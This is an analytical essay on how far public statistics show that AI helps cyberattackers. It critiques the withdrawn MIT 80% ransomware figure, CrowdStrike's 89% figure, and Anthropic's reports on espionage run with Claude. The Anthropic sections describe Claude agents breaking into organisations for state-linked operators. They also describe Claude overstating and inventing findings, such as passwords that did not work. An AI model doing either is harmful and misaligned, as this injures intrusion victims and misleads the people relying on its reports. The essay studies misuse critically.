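# How reliable is the public evidence that AI helps real-world attackers?

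## What would show that AI helps attackers

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into someone else's computers, or to trick the people who use them, to steal, spy, extort or do damage. Attackers have automated parts of this work for decades. Since late 2022, when chatbots that write fluent prose and working code became widely available, security firms, AI companies and governments have published many claims that AI is making attacks more frequent or more successful. Are attackers succeeding more because of AI, and could the public tell if they were?

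The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by an international group of experts, found strong evidence that criminal and state-sponsored groups use AI in their operations. When the review came out in February, it was still uncertain whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, because cause and effect are hard to establish. AI models have become much better at hacking since then, which makes the question more pressing, but a model's abilities in a laboratory don't show whether AI has had that effect on real attacks.

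### The steps of an attack

In a hypothetical attack, a gang wants to extort money from an accounting firm. It reads the firm's website to learn who handles invoices, rents a server, and registers a web address that looks like a client's. Then it sends an email with an attachment. When an employee opens the attachment, the gang's program starts running on one laptop. This is called initial access, and most of the work is still ahead. The program installs itself so that it survives a restart, and contacts the rented server for instructions. The gang hunts for passwords, obtains an administrator's rights, disables the antivirus software, and moves from the laptop to the machine that holds the client files. It copies the files out, then encrypts the originals and demands payment for the key, which makes this a ransomware attack.

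Security specialists call such a sequence an attack chain. The American non-profit MITRE keeps a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour called ATT&CK. It sorts the steps into fifteen tactics, from reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) to impact (manipulating, interrupting or destroying its systems and data). Real attackers skip some steps and repeat others. The gang could have bought a stolen password instead of sending the email, or got in through a zero-day, a software flaw that has no fix yet.

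The chain matters for measurement because an attack fails if any step it needs fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack has six steps and each works 80% of the time, independently of the rest. The whole attack then works 26% of the time, and an AI tool that made one step always work would raise that only to 33%. Now suppose five steps almost always work, but the sixth works only 10% of the time. A tool that raised the sixth to 20% would double the number of successful attacks. So a finding that AI is very good at some step, such as writing the email, means little unless we know where attackers usually get stuck.

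Attackers differ a lot. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in January 2024, sorts them into three groups: highly capable states; other capable states, companies that sell hacking to governments, and organised crime; and less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists, who attack for a political cause. The NCSC expected the least-skilled group to gain a lot from AI in phishing (sending deceptive messages), though from a low base, and to gain nothing in moving through a network once inside. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026) that groups in the middle gain most, because they know enough to check what the AI produces but used to lack the resources to work at scale. Either view could be right. A single figure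 for how much AI helps "attackers" would hide large differences between these groups.

### Four claims that often travel as one

"AI helps attackers" can mean at least four things, and they need very different evidence.

The easiest claim to show is that attackers use AI. One good case proves it, such as a log in which someone asks a chatbot for malicious code, or a piece of malware that contacts an AI service while it runs. Showing how common this is requires a denominator, such as the total number of attempts or attackers. Forty AI-assisted attacks would be a major change if there were only fifty attacks in total, but a minor one if there were fifty thousand.

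Another claim is that AI makes attackers faster or cheaper. CSIS argues roughly this, that attackers use old methods with less time and money. Evidence for it would be the hours or costs of the same task with and without AI. A trend in speed alone isn't enough. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by the NCSC in May 2025, reports that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first exploitation had shrunk to days, and predicts that AI will shorten it further. But the NCSC had already noted the shortening in January 2024, so newer models can't have caused all of it.

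A stronger claim is that AI raises attackers' success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach their goal. Measuring this requires counting failed attempts too, and hardly anyone publishes those. Attackers can easily make heavy use of AI without getting good results. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports the view of Selena Larson, a researcher at the security firm Proofpoint, that reliance on AI has led attackers to make many mistakes, with little evidence of greater sophistication. Her view is an expert's impression of the attacks her firm sees, not a measured success rate.

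Finally, AI may raise total harm, which is what most people care about and which depends on more than the success rate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates expected yearly damage from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. Harm can therefore rise while the success rate falls. In an invented example, skilled attackers make 100 attempts a year and succeed in 10. AI then lets novices who would otherwise have stayed out make another 1,000 attempts, of which 10 succeed. Breaches double from 10 to 20, while the success rate drops from 10% to under 2%. The mechanism is plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that AI's contribution to the rise in data theft is probably secondary to other causes, but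 also that some of the people involved would be unlikely to attack at all without AI.

Survey questions can combine separate claims. In Darktrace's *The Threat Landscape*, a security vendor's survey, 87% of respondents agreed that AI is significantly increasing the "sophistication and success rate of malware". A respondent who has seen sophisticated malware but doesn't know how often it works can only agree or disagree with both claims at once, so the 87% measures how worried respondents are.

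### Compared with what?

Any claim that goes beyond saying attackers use AI depends on a comparison with what the same attackers would have achieved without it. The difference is called uplift. Murray and colleagues divide uplift into a higher chance that an attack works, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to go after bigger and better-defended victims.

Nobody can watch the same attacker carry out the same attack with and without AI under otherwise identical conditions, so researchers usually run a randomised controlled trial. They assign people by chance to a group with the tool or a group without it, so that any other differences between the groups are due to luck. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run such studies or were running them. They point out that "uplift" is a slightly unfortunate name, since some studies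 find that AI doesn't improve performance. Their interviewees also had trouble deciding what "without AI" should mean now that so many everyday tools include AI. Attackers already had search engines, hacking forums and ready-made malware, so AI's uplift is only what it adds to those.

Comparing gangs that use AI with gangs that don't is less reliable than running the trial, because the gangs that pick up new tools early may simply be better at attacking. The comparison would then suffer from selection bias, meaning that the two groups already differed in ways that affect their results.

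### From attempts to headlines

Most public evidence consists of counts of attacks that someone has noticed, written up and attributed to AI. It helps to write out how such a count comes about:

published AI attacks = attempts × success rate × chance of detection × chance that the case is published and labelled as AI

"Attempts" here means attempts in which the attacker used AI. Each later factor is conditional on the earlier ones, so the chance of detection, for example, is the chance that someone detects a breach that has already succeeded. Only the first two factors describe what attackers do and achieve. The third also depends on defenders, and the last depends almost entirely on the people who write reports.

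In a hypothetical example, attackers make 1,000 attempts and 2% succeed, causing 20 breaches. Doubling the attempts to 2,000 doubles the breaches to 40 without changing the success rate. Suppose also that defenders detect half of all breaches, and that one in five detected cases is made public and labeled as involving AI. The table shows how the number of published cases changes as these numbers vary.

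| Invented scenario | Attempts | Success rate | Breaches | Detected | Published as AI | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 50% | 20% | 2 |
| Twice the attempts | 2,000 | 2% | 40 | 50% | 20% | 4 |
| Twice the chance of publication | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 50% | 40% | 4 |
| Twice the success rate | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 50% | 20% | 4 |
| Twice the success rate, half the detection | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 25% | 20% | 2 |

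Three different scenarios could lead to the same headline, "AI attacks double". In one of them, attackers have achieved nothing extra, but journalists or analysts have become keener to publish. In the bottom row, AI has made attacks both more effective and harder to notice, yet the public count stays flat. The count also doubles if all four factors rise together by only 19% each.

Even counts of attempted attacks need careful interpretation, because the number that use AI can rise while the total stays the same. This happens if a gang that used to write its emails by hand starts writing them with a chatbot.

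Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, reported the security firm's warning that the number of AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year. CSIS gives an 89% increase from 2024 to 2025, but in attacks by AI-enabled *adversaries*, which could include attacks that a group known to use AI ran entirely by hand. Under either description, the figure counts attacks and can't be used to work out a success rate. In 2024, the NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI effectively. Such increases might be evidence of this, but a rise in observed attacks can also come from better detection, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

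Counts based on police reports can miss most successful attacks. In January 2023 the FBI revealed that its agents had spent seven months inside the systems of the ransomware gang Hive. The bureau's director, Christopher Wray, estimated that only 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement in that time, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023). That estimate presumably depended on a view from inside the gang that investigators rarely get. Commercial reports are also selective. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argue that security firms look at a subset of all threats and publish on "a subset of the subset", with a preference for advanced attacks on prominent victims. Charities and activist groups, which can't afford such firms, tend to be left out.

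The labels also change. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that the October release of ATT&CK added techniques that focus on AI or rely on it, so analysts now have AI labels for behaviour they would previously have filed elsewhere. One publication can also lead to another. An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems* (2026), summarises a CrowdStrike report, so anyone who counted entries as attacks would count that summary as an attack.

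### Who can see what

No one who produces evidence sees all four factors. AI companies write misuse reports, such as Anthropic's accounts of AI-run espionage and Guru, Moix and Klein's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), from their own telemetry (the logs of what happens on their service). They can read what an attacker asked for, but they often can't follow the attack to its end. They also can't see what happens on rival services or on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Security firms have telemetry from their customers' machines and can watch a break-in unfold, but they usually have to infer from traces whether the attacker used AI.

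Researchers who keep incident registers rely on published reports, so they can compare many cases but miss whatever others chose not to publish. Verizon, the American telecoms company, combines breach investigations from many organisations into yearly statistics. These cover far more victims than any one firm could, but mostly leave out failed attempts. Government agencies such as the NCSC can also use classified intelligence, which outsiders can't check.

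Experimenters can count failures, but only in less realistic conditions. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 people, run for the research institute RAND. RAND repeated the trial with AI agents, which are models that run tools and take many steps on their own, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Such trials can measure uplift directly, but on recruits and practice targets. Academics who send test phishing emails know exactly how many people received one and how many clicked, but learn nothing about the later steps of an attack. Researchers who run honeypots, decoy computers that record whoever attacks them, see every attempt on the decoy but not what the same attackers do to real companies. AI developers and outside testers set models capture-the-flag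 challenges, which are practice hacking tasks with a hidden piece of text to find. They can score a model precisely without knowing how much it would help a criminal. Risk modellers such as Murray and colleagues try to combine all this into one estimate of harm, and have to ask experts to guess any factor that nobody has measured.

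## The withdrawn claim that 80% of ransomware attacks use AI

Most public statistics on AI-assisted attacks leave out the total number of attacks. An apparent exception was *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025 by two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk. The four wrote that they had studied about 2,800 ransomware attacks and that AI "drives 80%" of them.

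Later, the paper makes a weaker claim, that 80.83% of the attacks "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". That figure includes every attack by a group that uses AI, even if AI played no part in the attack itself. For example, if a gang had once used a chatbot to polish a ransom note, all its attacks that year would count toward the 80%.

Journalists repeated the stronger version of the claim. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on a security trade site, that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence". TechRadar ran the headline *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*. MIT Sloan also promoted the finding in an article on its website.

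### The criticism and the withdrawal

That autumn, people who track ransomware gangs professionally criticized the paper. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, called it "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He objected that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI, and said he monitored many of these groups and knew the claim to be untrue. Marcus Hutchins, the malware analyst who stopped the WannaCry outbreak in 2017, wrote on LinkedIn that the paper seemed to count any group known to use AI "for anything in any capacity". The paper did not explain how even that was determined.

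Some of the critics' points concern the paper's examples rather than its 80% figure. Hutchins complained that several of the groups had died out before 2023. He presumably meant gangs such as Maze and Conti, which the paper uses to illustrate "AI-powered ransomware". Neither is in the 80% count, so removing them would not change the figure. The examples do show how loosely the paper uses the term. It lists WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as AI-powered, and it attributes LockBit's habit of encrypting files at night or at weekends to AI models. Used this way, "AI" covers almost any automation, which attackers have had for decades.

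Beaumont also argued, in a passage that appears in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, that firms which respond to break-ins still find attackers getting in the same old ways, such as through stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This is a weaker objection, since a gang could use AI to sort through stolen passwords and the responders would still record "stolen passwords". Neither critic published data on which groups use AI, so readers have to take their word for it. But the authors had published a figure to two decimal places, so it was up to them to support it.

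There was also a possible conflict of interest. Techzine reported that two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration. The paper's title page gives the two company authors' job titles, but the paper doesn't mention the board seats. It recommends automated, AI-driven risk assessment, with a footnote to a page on Safe Security's website.

MIT Sloan took the paper down and put up a notice that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel replied to critics that the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. The school's own article is still online under a new title, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, with an editor's note explaining that references to the working paper were removed while it is being updated. Infosecurity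 Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* describes the withdrawal as temporary, but there is no sign of a revised version as of early December 2026.

### Ten labels instead of 2,811 attacks

The paper includes a table of attacks by group and year, so anyone can recalculate the percentage. The 2024 column lists ten ransomware groups whose attacks add up to 2,811, exactly the paper's figure for all recorded ransomware events. The 80% therefore appears to be a share of the attacks by those ten groups, not of all ransomware attacks. The paper counts every attack by eight of the groups as AI-enabled, for a total of 2,272. It excludes only Play (340 attacks) and Medusa (199) and doesn't explain why, although the table's heading calls all ten groups "AI associated".

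This method produces a number from ten yes-or-no judgements, without requiring anyone to examine an attack. The result varies widely depending on those judgements.

| Groups that count as using AI | "AI" attacks in 2024 | Share of 2,811 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 2,811 | 100% |
| The eight that Siegel and colleagues chose | 2,272 | 81% |
| The eight without LockBit | 1,457 | 52% |
| The eight without LockBit and RansomHub | 909 | 32% |
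| FunkSec only | 74 | 3% |

LockBit alone accounts for 815 of the 2,811 attacks, so whether its attacks are counted as using AI changes the overall share by 29 percentage points. For estimating how common AI use is, the full sample is about as informative as a sample of ten.

The paper also describes the 2,811 attacks as covering 2023 and 2024, but they are all from 2024. The 2023 column provides a check on Siegel's first point, that AI use is increasing. The same eight groups made 2,262 of that year's 2,751 attacks, or 82%, so by the paper's own method, the share of ransomware attacks that use AI fell slightly in 2024. This isn't evidence of a real fall, because the method only detects changes in which gangs are active, not changes in AI use. For instance, LockBit's count dropped from 1,151 to 815 in 2024, the year that police from several countries seized its servers.

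### What the labels rest on

Siegel and colleagues cite one source for each of the eight labels. For LockBit, the source is *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors* (2023), an advisory from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in several countries. Its timeline of LockBit's technical development lists each new version of the software and a tool for stealing data, but has no entry about AI. For RansomHub, the source is the FBI's *#StopRansomware* (2024), another joint advisory. It describes the gang's attack chain from initial access to encryption and lists twelve tools that the attackers used, but neither the description nor the list mentions AI. These two groups account for 60% of the supposed AI attacks.

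The two citations therefore don't support the labels, though some LockBit or RansomHub attackers may still have used AI. Advisories describe what investigators found, and a chatbot that helped write an email may leave no evidence.

For Akira (314 attacks), the paper cites a web page whose title says the gang is "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", and uses this prediction to classify attacks from 2024. For DragonForce, it cites a page about an attack on one company. The evidence is strongest for FunkSec. The security firm Check Point described the group as allegedly powered by AI, and Infosecurity Magazine, though critical of the paper, accepts that FunkSec probably used generative AI to help develop its ransomware. If so, AI contributed to every attack that used that ransomware, and it makes some sense to label the whole group. But FunkSec made only 74 of the 2,811 attacks.

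Group labels are especially misleading for ransomware because one label can cover many independent attackers. LockBit and RansomHub are ransomware-as-a-service operations, in which a core team writes the software and outside attackers, called affiliates, carry out the break-ins, typically for a share of the ransom. CISA notes that LockBit's affiliates are numerous and unconnected, and that their methods vary significantly as a result. Someone also leaked the kit for building LockBit 3.0 in September 2022, which let people outside the operation use it. The FBI adds that RansomHub recruited affiliates from LockBit and ALPHV, another of the eight groups. One affiliate's use of a chatbot is therefore weak evidence about whether a group's other affiliates use one, and that affiliate may soon move to a rival group.

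The labels also have no dates. LockBit was the most widely deployed ransomware in the world in 2022, and ChatGPT came out on November 30 of that year. Anyone who applied the paper's label to 2022 would classify LockBit as "AI-enabled" for the eleven months before ChatGPT was released.

Even the attack counts are uncertain, since the paper gives no source for them. Such counts often come from leak sites, where gangs publish the names and stolen files of victims who refuse to pay. CISA warns that these sites show only some of LockBit's victims, and may show them months late. The listings can also be false. The French cybersecurity agency handled 80 LockBit alerts between July 2020 and 2023. In about 13% of them, it could neither confirm nor rule out a breach because the alert came from the gang's own claims online.

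### An old problem

Researchers criticized security statistics long before chatbots. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, examined surveys that ask people how much money they have lost to online crime. The title refers to surveys in which men report far more female partners than women report male ones. In a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, the two averages must match, and a few men who exaggerate wildly can account for much of the gap.

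Surveys of losses are even more easily distorted, because most people lose nothing and a few lose a great deal. Florêncio and Herley give the example of a survey of 1,000 people used to estimate losses in a population of 200 million. Each answer represents 200,000 people, so one respondent who claims a $50,000 loss adds $10 billion to the national estimate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 other respondents lost $100 each. They add $400 million to the estimate, bringing it to $10.4 billion, 96% of it from one person. If that person typed a zero too many and really lost $5,000, the correct estimate is $1.4 billion. If next year's survey includes no one with such a large loss, the estimate drops to $400 million, and online crime appears to have fallen by 96%. The errors don't cancel out, because people can overstate a loss by any amount but can't report a loss below zero. Florêncio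 and Herley found signs that in most such surveys, one or two answers made up more than half of the total.

The 80% figure is fragile for a similar reason to loss surveys. Ransomware attacks are concentrated in a few large groups, so one wrong answer about whether LockBit uses AI shifts the figure as much as eleven wrong answers about groups the size of FunkSec.

Vague terms also cause trouble. In 2011 the British government and the defence contractor Detica estimated that cybercrime cost the United Kingdom £27 billion a year, a figure that was widely disbelieved. In response, *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), by Ross Anderson and colleagues, separated what criminals earn, what victims lose, what society loses indirectly (for instance when people avoid online banking), and what everyone spends on defence. It gives no total, because people might quote one without the caveats. The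 categories can also differ enormously in size, so a phrase like "the cost of spam" could refer to very different amounts. One network of hijacked computers sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners around $2.7 million, while spending on spam prevention probably exceeded a billion dollars.

The meaning of a statistic can also change when someone cites it. Siegel and colleagues write that AI-generated phishing emails have increased by over 1,000% since 2022, citing a press release from SlashNext, an email security vendor. The press release's headline gives a 1,265% increase in phishing emails in general since ChatGPT's launch, but Siegel and colleagues describe it as an increase in emails written by AI.

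Anderson and colleagues also observed that cybercrime statistics run too high or too low depending on who collects them, and that some of the errors are deliberate, such as when security firms and agencies exaggerate threats. Even if a security firm's reports are all accurate, the alarming ones will be over-represented in public because the firm has little reason to publicise a quiet year. Its customers also aren't a random sample of potential victims, since they chose the product and could pay for it. If it signs up 30% more customers, it will see roughly 30% more attacks even if attackers change nothing. Pooling data from many organisations, as Verizon does for its yearly breach report, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

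### CrowdStrike's 89%

CrowdStrike, which sells security software, uses "adversary" to mean a named group of attackers. So the 89% rise it reported in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" again seems to be based on labeling groups as AI users, not on evidence about whether each attack used AI.

How much this matters depends on when CrowdStrike labels a group as using AI. Suppose its analysts knew of ten such groups in 2024, and each made 100 attacks that year, for a total of 1,000. In 2025 every group attacks at the same rate, but the analysts learn that nine more groups, each also making 100 attacks a year, were already using chatbots in 2024. If CrowdStrike adds them to the 2025 count without revising the 2024 count, the total rises 90%, from 1,000 to 1,900, even though neither the number of attacks nor the use of AI has increased.

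CrowdStrike may have avoided this by keeping the list of groups fixed. Then the 89% would reflect a real increase in the attacks it observed from those groups, and it would need to be compared with the growth in other groups' attacks over the same period. AI would have little to do with the increase if other groups' attacks grew by 85%. The 89% would be interesting if they grew by only 10%, though gangs that adopt new tools early may be growing faster anyway. Palmer's news report contains neither the list of groups nor a growth rate for the rest, so the 89% is weak evidence even for the claim that more attacks involve AI.

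The individual cases behind the figure are more informative. Fancy Bear, a hacking group that works for the Russian state, used a program called LameHug against targets in Ukraine. The program included prompts for a language model, which helped it survey the victim's computer and collect documents. In its closest look at one of the group's AI tools, CrowdStrike judged that LameHug was not meaningfully more effective or sophisticated than traditional malware. If Fancy Bear is on the list of AI-enabled adversaries, as seems likely, all its attacks still push up the 89%.

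### What only the vendors see

Security firms are nevertheless hard to replace as a source, since their software runs on victims' machines and companies call in their staff after a break-in. They also don't always exaggerate the threat. A speaker from Sophos, another large security firm, told an audience that the company sees and stops a lot of attacks and that "the vast majority aren't AI enabled". Sophos sells security products and gains little from saying this, so the statement deserves more trust than a security firm's claim that most attacks use AI. Still, it has some of the same gaps as the 80% claim. "AI enabled" could mean several things, and Sophos can't usually tell whether a chatbot wrote an email that its software blocked. The statement is good evidence that attacks with visible signs of AI were a small minority of those Sophos saw, but weaker evidence about hidden uses.

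Vendor reports are most useful when they describe a single intrusion in detail. IBM's incident responders found a program on a machine that ransomware attackers had broken into. They judged it to be AI-generated and named it Slopoly. Palo Alto Networks, a competitor, soon reported similar observations from its own cases. These reports provide evidence about particular attacks, which the MIT paper and CrowdStrike's percentage do not. The IBM team couldn't recover the commands that the attackers had run through Slopoly, but thought the attackers were probably testing it in a live attack. The attackers introduced it late and also used several other backdoors, so the break-in might have worked just as well without it.

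## Anthropic's reports of AI-run espionage, 2025 and 2026

IBM's responders had the attackers' program but not the commands that went through it. AI companies do have the commands, though they often don't know the outcome. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack from an AI company's perspective, and security researchers began to dispute it within a day.

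Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming. The software assigned tasks to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. A human operator entered a target, and Claude then surveyed the target's systems, looked for a weakness and wrote code to exploit it. Once the operator approved, Claude broke in, collected passwords, moved on to other machines and sorted through the data it found. The operator made the final decision on what to steal.

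Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It also found that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

### What the 80 to 90% counts

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. It based this on the speed of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but published no formula and didn't define a unit of work. At the peak, Claude carried out several operations per second. That rate is good evidence that nobody was typing the instructions by hand, but it isn't enough to calculate Claude's share of the work.

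In the report's two worked examples, Claude's share of the work depends on the unit used to measure it. In one, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the operator spends five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, Claude's share is about 95 to 97%. Measured by the actions that Anthropic lists, it is 14 of 16 (88%) for the break-in and 9 of 11 (82%) for the database. Those two figures fall between 80 and 90%, perhaps by coincidence, but Anthropic could have divided the same work into more or fewer actions. It groups Claude's 14 break-in actions under five headings, and counting the headings instead would cut Claude's share to 5 of 7, or 71%.

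None of these calculations includes the work of building the software around Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that the hardest part of the system and "human intensive" in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people spent 300 hours building the software, and that Claude then worked for ten hours on each of 30 targets, with half an hour of human supervision per target. Claude would have done 95% of the work during the attacks but only 49% of the work overall. The overall share would rise if the attackers reused the software on another 30 targets.

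Claude's share of the work includes wasted effort, so it rises if Claude makes up a password and then tries it on 50 machines.

Even an exact figure would measure only Claude's share of the work. To measure how much Claude helped the attackers, we'd need to know how the campaign would have gone without it. GTG-1002 relied mostly on standard open-source hacking tools, and an ordinary network scanner already performs nearly all the steps of a scan once someone starts it. Some of the 80 to 90% attributed to Claude is therefore probably work that a simple script would have done. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, praised Anthropic for publishing the case but complained that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had really sped up.

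Anthropic also described the figure differently to Congress. Logan Graham, who heads the company's Frontier Red Team, testified to two House subcommittees in December 2025. IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reports that he described the 80 to 90% as a share of the human tasks needed for an effective attack. In the original report, it was a share of the work in a campaign that failed against most of its targets.

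Klein gave CyberScoop an estimate that comes much closer to measuring uplift. He thought the same work would have taken "a team of about 10 folks" without AI. That is the right comparison, and he had access to the logs. But Anthropic hasn't published how he arrived at ten, or how many people GTG-1002 actually employed, including those who built the software. By his estimate, Claude doubled what each person could do if the group employed five people, and increased it tenfold if it employed one.

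### The objections

Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticized the MIT ransomware paper, objected that Anthropic's report had no indicators of compromise. Toby Murray (2025) explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that security researchers care about these because another organisation can use a list of the attackers' servers and tools to check its own records for signs of the same campaign. The Stack pointed out that Anthropic didn't even name the open-source tools. Klein replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it has agreements with.

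Publishing the indicators would have helped defenders and let outsiders confirm that the attacks took place. It would have done little to support the claim that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, because a server address doesn't show whether a person or a model typed the commands. The Stack contrasts Anthropic's report with an October 2025 report by the security firm Volexity about another group with suspected links to China. Volexity published indicators, but it had to infer from outside that the group used a language model, partly from the attackers' senseless decisions, and it conceded that no single clue was conclusive. Outsiders could therefore check the attack Volexity described, but not its claim that the attackers used AI. Anthropic had excellent evidence about the AI's role, but it gave outsiders no way to check that role or the attacks themselves.

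Anthropic has good reason not to publish the raw logs. They can contain the victim's passwords, network layout and stolen files, and other attackers could learn from them. But Anthropic could still have published summary figures, such as the number of times a human stepped in or the share of Claude's reported passwords that worked.

Critics also pointed out that the attackers used familiar tools. According to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), many researchers compared AI's contribution to that of Metasploit, a decades-old hacking toolkit that is useful but hasn't made attacks much more severe. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Claude invented new kinds of attack, but Anthropic's main claim was that Claude had replaced labour, and AI can save a group a great deal of labour even with old tools. In the same article,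 Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. His objection is weaker now, because coding agents have improved so much since November 2025 that ordinary programmers routinely have them work unsupervised for long stretches.

The low success rate is harder to interpret. Ars Technica asked whether the group would have broken into more organisations by traditional methods. Nobody can answer, because there is no figure for how often human spies get into similar targets. If "a handful" means four, the group succeeded about 13% of the time, which would be poor against small businesses but might be excellent against large technology companies and governments. Anthropic also banned the group's accounts one after another during a ten-day investigation, which may have cut off intrusions that would have succeeded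 later.

Anthropic gives no breakdown of why the other attempts failed, so it is unclear whether better models would succeed more often. Murray suggests that Claude's false reports may be the cause, in which case better models would fix the problem. Beaumont expected existing defences to catch the familiar tools, and a better model would help with that only if it could also disguise the tools.

Anthropic stands to gain commercially if people believe its models are powerful, and its report recommends using AI for defence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. LeCun had an interest of his own, since Meta gave away open-weight models. However, Anthropic was also admitting that spies had used its product against governments for a while before it noticed, and that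 the product had given the spies false information. Commercial interest seems a good reason to distrust phrases such as "fundamental shift", and a weaker reason to doubt that the attack happened.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for a Chinese state group to choose an American company that would probably catch it, when it could use private models. She suspected that the hackers wanted publicity. If she's right, GTG-1002 is weak evidence of how Chinese spies normally work.

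### A longer report with more numbers

Ten months later, Anthropic addressed some of these complaints in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from hacking and fraud to propaganda and weapons, and it publishes indicators for many of them. Anthropic writes that the cases are the most notable and novel it found and "aren't typical misuse". They therefore can't show how common such attacks are, and averaging them would describe only the most successful or inventive criminals. Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts provides a wider sample.

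None of the hacking cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models, so the report is also weak evidence of what attackers could do with them.

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and looks for it in speed, scale and depth. It doesn't define depth, which seems to cover both how far an attacker gets and how much specialist knowledge the attack draws on. The definition of uplift is close to what a researcher would want, but applying it requires figures for the harm with and without AI in each case. For the hacking cases, Anthropic gives only the figures with AI.

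Still, several cases come with a count of targets, which is rare in this field.

| Group | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | Targets | Known break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (2025) | Chinese state-sponsored group | about 30 | "a handful" |
| GTG-20006 | Russian espionage group | more than 20 | at least 8 |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group, including two students | about 50 | at least 3 |
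| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | at least 14 |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal | about 30 AI companies | not stated |

The lone hacktivist's success rate of at least 33% was higher than the Chinese state's, but the hacktivist attacked political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, which are presumably easier to break into than technology giants. Success rates also depend on what counts as a target. Anthropic counts more than 20 organisations that GTG-20006 targeted in its planning, reconnaissance or live attacks, yet also writes that the group scanned the systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government bodies. Counting every scanned organisation as an attempt gives a far lower success rate than counting only serious attacks.

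The report includes clear failures. The criminal GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. GTG-50020 had earlier stolen about 26 gigabytes of data from another victim, so the failure doesn't show a lack of skill. Outside hacking, a group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired the rocket, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong.

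The sections on other kinds of misuse are also more careful about uplift. In a biology case, Anthropic read the exchanges, compared them with what it knew from tests of the two weak models involved, and judged that Claude had given mainly "clerical" help. For propaganda, it used a published six-category scale of how far content had spread, and found that most of it reached few real people. The report has no equivalent scale for hacking or fraud. In one fraud case, a Chinese company's network of dating apps used 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, but Anthropic doesn't say how much money those people lost.

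In its new report, Anthropic warns that autonomy and harm are separate, and that a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. By that account, the most famous number in the old report, the 90% of the work done by an AI agent, is little indication of how bad the attack was.

### A Russian campaign that Microsoft also saw

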